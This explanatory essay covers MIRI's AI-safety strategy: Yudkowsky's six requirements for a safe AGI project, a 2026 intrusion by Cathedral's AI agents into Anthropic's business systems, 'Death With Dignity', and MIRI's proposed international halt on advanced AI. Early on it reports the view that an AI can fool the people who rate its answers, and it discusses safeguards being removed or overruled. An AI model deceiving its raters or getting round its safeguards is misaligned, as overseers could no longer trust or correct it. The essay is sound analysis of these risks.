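The summary therefore recommends a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities these tasks require, because every further ability makes alignment harder. Bensinger adds that "minimal" describes the abilities, and that developers should still work as hard as they can on alignment. They would also need to understand the system's problem-solving well enough to write down and check every assumption its safety depends on.

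Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, doubted that a limited task makes alignment easier. She argued that if an AI is told to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects, nearly all the difficulty lies in defining "undesirable side effects". What an agent ultimately wants might have a shorter mathematical definition than that phrase. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knows how to extract what humans want from data gathered while AIs are still weak enough to be safe, since an AI can fool the people who rate its answers. He thinks training an AI to pursue humanity's deeper wishes is much harder than training it to accept correction.

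### Six requirements

Yudkowsky wrote *Six Dimensions* in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good AGI project would look like. Bensinger says MIRI staff had wanted to release it for years but never managed a revision they were happy with, so they published it almost unedited in May 2022. It describes several levels for each requirement, from "token" upwards, of which only "adequate" or better is good enough. Token security, for instance, means random people can't wander through the building.

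| Requirement | What counts as adequate | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Everyone in charge, including the whole board, understands how difficult and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may be ready to erase the disks. | Directors release the AI or overrule its safeguards. |
| Research closure | Everyone on the project agrees with keeping its research secret, and people learn only what they need to know. | Published ideas help a less careful project catch up. |
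| Operational security | Even a major government can't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff undergo screening like that for a security clearance, and the AI runs in a guarded room with no outside connection. | A thief removes the safeguards and runs the AI. |
| Commitment to the common good | Leaders and staff aim in the long run at what humanity would want if it knew more and thought better. In the short run, their priority is not to harm humanity themselves. | Those in control use the AI for their own ends, or force a hasty idea of the good on everyone. |
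| Alignment mindset | The technical leader has already devised deep new alignment methods and has the authority to insist on them. Everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard. | The project mistakes a superficial fix for a solution. |
| Sufficient resources | The project can get things done two years before anyone else. | Competitors leave it no time for safety work. |

Yudkowsky thought that in 2017 a researcher who wanted to serve the common good had no project to join. MIRI likewise found no project that met all the conditions in its strategy summary. Yudkowsky did not grade every company on every requirement. On resources, he thought DeepMind was the obvious candidate for "adequate", though it would have to keep more of its research secret to preserve its lead, and he put OpenAI at the token level. On command, he wrote that OpenAI did not reach even the token level if Elon Musk, then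 on its board, could sway a majority of the other members. Musk had apparently wanted in 2015 to publish the code of superhuman AI.

He considered alignment mindset especially hard to acquire, because people who lack it can't tell who has it. A government or billionaire starting a safe AI project will struggle to tell someone who thinks deeply about safety from someone who merely talks about it. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* (2023) describes a similar confusion. When asked which organisations were adequate, someone listed those that seemed generally trustworthy, including Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. The post's author didn't consider Lightcone a highly reliable organisation in the required sense. Honest, well-meaning people may still lack the particular skills needed to build AGI safely.

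The requirements are strict because Yudkowsky expects a dangerous interval of at least a year. During that time, the project has an AI that it can't yet align well enough for a pivotal act, but that anyone could use to destroy the world by removing its safeguards and running it at full power. An ordinary company can improve its security after a theft, but if this AI is stolen, the thief may make the first critical try, and the project's own precautions won't help. Strength in one area also doesn't compensate for weakness in another. Yudkowsky notes that if a project with thorough staff screening merges with one that has only confidentiality agreements, the combined project includes unscreened people.

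The requirement that the people in control be humble about their own ideas of the good partly addresses Christiano's worry about power. But other governments would have no way to check whether they met it. The secrecy Yudkowsky wants would also make it harder for those governments to tell a responsible project from one planning to seize power, which would add to the fear Critch describes.

### The Cathedral intrusion

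A case from October 2026 suggests how demanding the security requirement is. Cathedral, a cybersecurity startup founded by former staff of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, said its AI agents found ways into sensitive systems at Anthropic in less than 12 hours. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reports that the agents exploited flaws in other companies' business software and reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

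Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of its sales, personnel and IT systems and accessed business contacts and some basic account records. It said they did not get source code, users' conversations or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The researchers had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), adds that, according to Anthropic, its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access the same day.

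The two companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic has a programme that rewards outsiders for finding flaws, and it accused Cathedral of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to the bare minimum, as good practice requires. Both have an interest in their version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic has a reputation to protect. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the *Washington Post*. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem that many companies share, and that Anthropic could have managed its outside suppliers better.

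Neither company made this comparison with Yudkowsky's standard. By Anthropic's account, nobody took the code or the weights, so the intrusion doesn't show a failure of the central requirement. But under *Six Dimensions*, a project should also protect any information that would let someone recreate the code within about a year. The messages that Cathedral reached included discussions of advanced models. Internal discussions are an obvious place to look for such information, though neither side has said that these contained any.

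Salary details and private messages could also help a spy agency decide which employees to approach. This is one reason for the staff screening Yudkowsky wanted. His standard assumes an opponent that has a government's resources and tries to avoid detection. Cathedral had far fewer resources and reported its own intrusion, so the case is weak evidence of whether Anthropic could keep out an intelligence service.

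## Why did MIRI turn to calling for an international halt?

In early 2022 MIRI's leaders had no alignment method they trusted and knew of no AI project that met their standards. On 1 April, Yudkowsky announced in a post that MIRI had adopted a new "Death With Dignity" strategy. He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should instead help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

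### Death with dignity

Many readers couldn't tell how serious he was. Near the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether it is an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky replies "Why, of course!" and then tells the reader to decide by working out what is true. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a MIRI colleague explained that only the title and that reply were jokes. Yudkowsky's pessimism was real, though he didn't mean his "0%" chance of survival literally. MIRI had not given up, and its staff did not all share his odds. When the colleague surveyed them a year earlier, the five who answered put the risk at 66% to 98%.

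Yudkowsky defined dignity as humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of survival divided by the chance of extinction, p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about one bit, because the odds go from 1:99 to 2:98. Raising it from 50% to 67% is a gain of 17 percentage points instead of one, but it also adds about one bit, because the odds go from 1:1 to about 2:1.

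He chose this scale because he pictures the probability of success as an S-shaped curve. Near the bottom, a lot of good work barely raises it, so someone who counts percentage points may conclude that nothing is worth doing. On a log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, so the same work counts equally anywhere along it.

The scale is less useful for judging gambles. Suppose humanity's chance of survival is 1%, and a desperate scheme is equally likely to raise it to 10% or lower it to 0.01%. The average chance rises to about 5%, but the average log odds fall by 1.6 bits. Someone who only wanted humanity to survive would take the gamble. Yudkowsky would probably reply that the 10% isn't real, because he thinks a plan in this field that looks 40% likely to work has no real chance, and one that looks certain to work has perhaps a 50% chance.

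Yudkowsky also warned against basing plans on convenient assumptions. People are tempted to assume their scheme can work because everyone is dead anyway if it can't. He objected that they rarely stop at one such assumption. Someone who makes five independent assumptions, each 20% likely, is planning for a world with a probability of about 1 in 3,000 (0.2⁵). He thought that if humanity survived, it would be because something unexpected made the problem easier and people who had kept facing the facts were ready to use it.

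He rejected drastic acts for a similar reason. He thought no extreme and unethical act would save the world, and he saw no point in breaking his ethics for a plan that would fail. He also refused to lie about the odds to keep people calm, because people he had deceived would have no reason to believe him when a real chance appeared.

Some readers found the post useful, including one who wrote that it had helped convince them to work on alignment because the experts clearly didn't have the problem under control. But a prominent reply said the attitude amounted to giving up, and another reader said the post had brought them to tears. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response post, called the framing demotivating and depressing. Its alternative, playing to your outs, comes from card games, where a losing player's outs are the cards that could still win.

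At this point Yudkowsky didn't think politics was the solution. He wrote that getting people to listen was not the main problem, because other developers would go ahead even if DeepMind and Anthropic held back.

### From research to politics

MIRI's own research had been in trouble for some time. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for better plans. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that it had changed course during 2023. He listed three objectives:

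1. Policy: make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans.
2. Communications: explain the danger to a broad audience, mainly in support of the first objective.
3. Research: continue some work on alignment, along with research that supports the other two objectives.

Bourgon expected MIRI to prioritize policy and communications over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. But the public and policymakers had become much more willing to discuss extinction since the release of ChatGPT. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for a worldwide moratorium, and his article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction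 from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

Until then, MIRI had put more hope in using an aligned AI to stop the spread of AGI, for example through a pivotal act. Bourgon still thought policy was very unlikely to save humanity, but he thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to. The events of 2023 showed that people would listen, but they are much weaker evidence that rival governments would sign a treaty.

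Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI had more to offer in research, and for the next one to three years she expected more from influencing AI companies and scientific opinion than from regulation.

In its May 2024 communications strategy, MIRI (2024) stated its objective as "Shut it Down". It argued that governments would pass strong enough laws only if policymakers really understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. It therefore chose to speak bluntly and leave the bargaining to other organisations. It also made the smaller request that governments and companies prepare an "off-switch", the legal and technical ability to stop dangerous AI development if they later decide to. By December, MIRI was calling an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments made an international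 effort to suspend research on the most advanced AI.

### What the draft agreement would do

Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out in September 2025. Two months later, MIRI's technical governance team published a detailed plan for an international halt, an enforced agreement among governments to stop the development of more capable general AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead the agreement and bring in as many other countries as possible.

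The agreement would limit the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and anything larger would be illegal. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a lower ceiling of 10²³ for further training of an existing model. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, would have exceeded the limit, as would about 30 models that developers had trained with more than 10²⁵ by 2025. People could keep using existing models.

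To enforce this, governments would control AI chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move to a monitored site. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, notes that this threshold is twice the limit the book calls clearly safe. Governments would look for hidden clusters through sales records, power consumption, spying, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. New chips would be easier to track, because Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them, and only ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs.

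The chip limit allows unmonitored clusters of up to sixteen H100s, which together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed. A cluster that size would take two years to reach the training limit of 10²⁴ operations, which is slow enough to discourage cheating. But it could reach the 10²³ ceiling for further training in about ten weeks, so the chip limit protects that ceiling much less well.

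The agreement would also restrict research into more efficient AI chips and better methods of training general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars. Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy, sanctions and export controls. As a last resort, they could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on a facility developing superintelligence. They would have to explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others and end the attacks once the work stopped. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

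The version on the book's website lets a council of 15 countries approve inspections by majority vote. The later plan starts with a council of two, the United States and China, which must both agree. This reflects who has the power, but it seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. That is presumably one reason the plan also relies on each country's own intelligence services.

### Why a national ban or an attack would not be enough

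Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the ban elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) similarly argues that living in a city without data centres wouldn't protect anyone, because a superintelligence in Iceland could kill people everywhere.

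Yudkowsky wrote the essay in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He accepts that a ban rests on force, but he distinguishes force that people can predict and avoid by obeying a known law from attacks that could come from anybody. He argues that only the first kind can apply everywhere at once. If the researcher about to make the next advance died, someone else would make a different one a few months later, and if a government ruined one company, its rivals would buy the chips. Stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. Violence also loses a movement public sympathy.

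One commenter objected that states can be lawless and unpredictable, so state force is not always lawful. Another doubted the statistics that show peaceful movements succeeding more often, since violent movements that win tend to hide or justify what they did. That may be right, but Yudkowsky's main argument, that a single attack can't stop a worldwide industry, doesn't depend on those statistics.

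In *TIME* in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that states should be willing to destroy "a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He thinks stating this plainly makes war less likely, because countries can avoid a response they know is coming. In his example, North Korea builds an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips and ignores a warning, and conventional missiles then destroy the data centre. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, but he would accept that risk. This is probably the most dangerous part of the proposal, and its safety depends on his guess about how a nuclear-armed government would react being right.

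### What the pause is for

MIRI doesn't want a permanent ban. In 2024 it said it would be tragic if humanity never built smarter-than-human AI. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of demonstrated success, experts agreed on methods that work for superintelligence, and a cautious project under global monitoring was ready to proceed. They think this could take decades.

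According to Bourgon's update, Yudkowsky and Soares think people at today's level of intelligence shouldn't be attempting alignment at all. They would rather use the time a halt provided to enhance human intelligence, for instance by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. One reader replied that such technology is many decades away, which would require a very long halt. Another reader thought that even a kind person could destroy humanity by accident after becoming superintelligent and running for millions of subjective years.

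### Does the halt contradict the 2022 list?

In point 4 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky argued that humanity can't simply decide not to build AGI, which is roughly what he now asks it to do. But he had allowed one exception, a severe halt to both hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. The draft agreement tries to meet that condition by restricting research as well as chips.

So the two positions are logically consistent. MIRI changed its view of which unlikely plan had the best chance of working. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky saw no "visible option" of everyone retreating to safe, weak systems, but after 2023 MIRI thought there was a slim chance of such a retreat.

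The draft might only postpone the deadline. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that today needs 100 times the legal limit would fit under it in a little over four years. If the research ban slowed progress to a factor of three every decade, it would take about 42 years. That would be a large gain, but governments would still have to keep lowering the limit, find a solution to alignment in time, or stop the research almost completely.

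### Objections and replies

Verification is the most obvious difficulty, since governments can't count algorithms the way they count missiles. MIRI replies that training the most advanced AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and that probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. Scher and colleagues admit that this approach works only while AI needs so much computing power. The transformer, the design behind current language models, saved about two years of ordinary progress, and another invention like it could come with little warning.

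The plan also leaves existing models running. It warns that controls on training alone would no longer be enough once AI could substantially automate AI development, because developers could then use existing models to find more efficient algorithms. That point may already be close. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). An agreement written for 2025 might therefore need much more intrusive controls by the time anyone signed it.

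A country might also defect by seizing the monitored chips and starting to train AI before others could respond. Destroying the chips and the factories would lengthen the time a defector needs to a decade or more, but MIRI's team chose monitoring because it seemed politically easier and would preserve the safe uses of AI. They are betting that member countries would notice a defection quickly and be willing to act.

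Critics also fear that a ban would give governments too much power. MIRI's team concede that a state could abuse the power to track chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling an aligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky adds that the world slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a global tyranny. The nuclear precedent is the better reply, because the argument about who would control a superintelligence assumes that somebody aligns one, which MIRI doesn't expect.

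MIRI's team accepts that a halt would deprive the world of useful new AI, but argues that even a 10% chance of extinction would be intolerable in any other field. This argument is persuasive to people who think the risk is that high, but much less so to those who think it is tiny or that careful developers could easily reduce it.

Scher and colleagues argue that a short pause in which AIs do the alignment research would be an irresponsible gamble, though they don't say the plan must fail. They share Hubinger's worry about whether people could trust such AIs, and add that early AGIs may be too weak to solve the problem, while stronger ones are more dangerous to build.

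Finally, the ban may get only one chance too. MIRI writes that nobody can be allowed to build superintelligence "even once", and notes that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a secret project had a 1% chance of succeeding each year, the chance of at least one success in 30 years would be about 26%. Most violations could be corrected, however, because inspectors who found an illegal cluster could shut it down before it produced anything. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement might still fail, and that leaders might have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of abandoning the ban and building superintelligence themselves.

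### Where governments stand in late 2026

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States, pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. According to Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also direct the government to seek agreements against superintelligence anywhere in the world. That clause brings the bill closer to the international halt MIRI wants than an ordinary national ban would be.

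Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches human abilities across a broad range of tasks. The bill also outlaws systems with any of six "precursor" traits, including the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason writer Del Schlangen objects that this would criminalise models already in use, since the sponsors themselves said today's models can automate such research. Supporters of a halt might welcome that, but it makes the bill much harder to pass. In November Casar suggested a narrower "skinny bill" against AI that builds better AI, hoping it might attract some Republicans.

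Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) says the original bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress and notes that President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind nevertheless endorsed the bill. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports a bill with a similar aim in Britain.

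MIRI's influence on these bills is hard to establish. When Sanders and Casar announced theirs, they cited recent incidents and the AI companies' broken promises, not MIRI's work. MIRI reports that members of both houses of Congress have asked it for concrete proposals. Yudkowsky says he told supporters of an earlier plan to ban new data centres that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country, and that they later added a restriction on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. He says only that his words "plausibly" had an effect. His description fits Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted that March.

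MIRI doesn't expect governments to adopt its agreement all at once. It proposes that the United States and China first promise not to use AI for acts such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and warn each other of large training runs before negotiating limits they can verify. By late 2026 the two governments were holding talks about AI but had not agreed to stop developing it.
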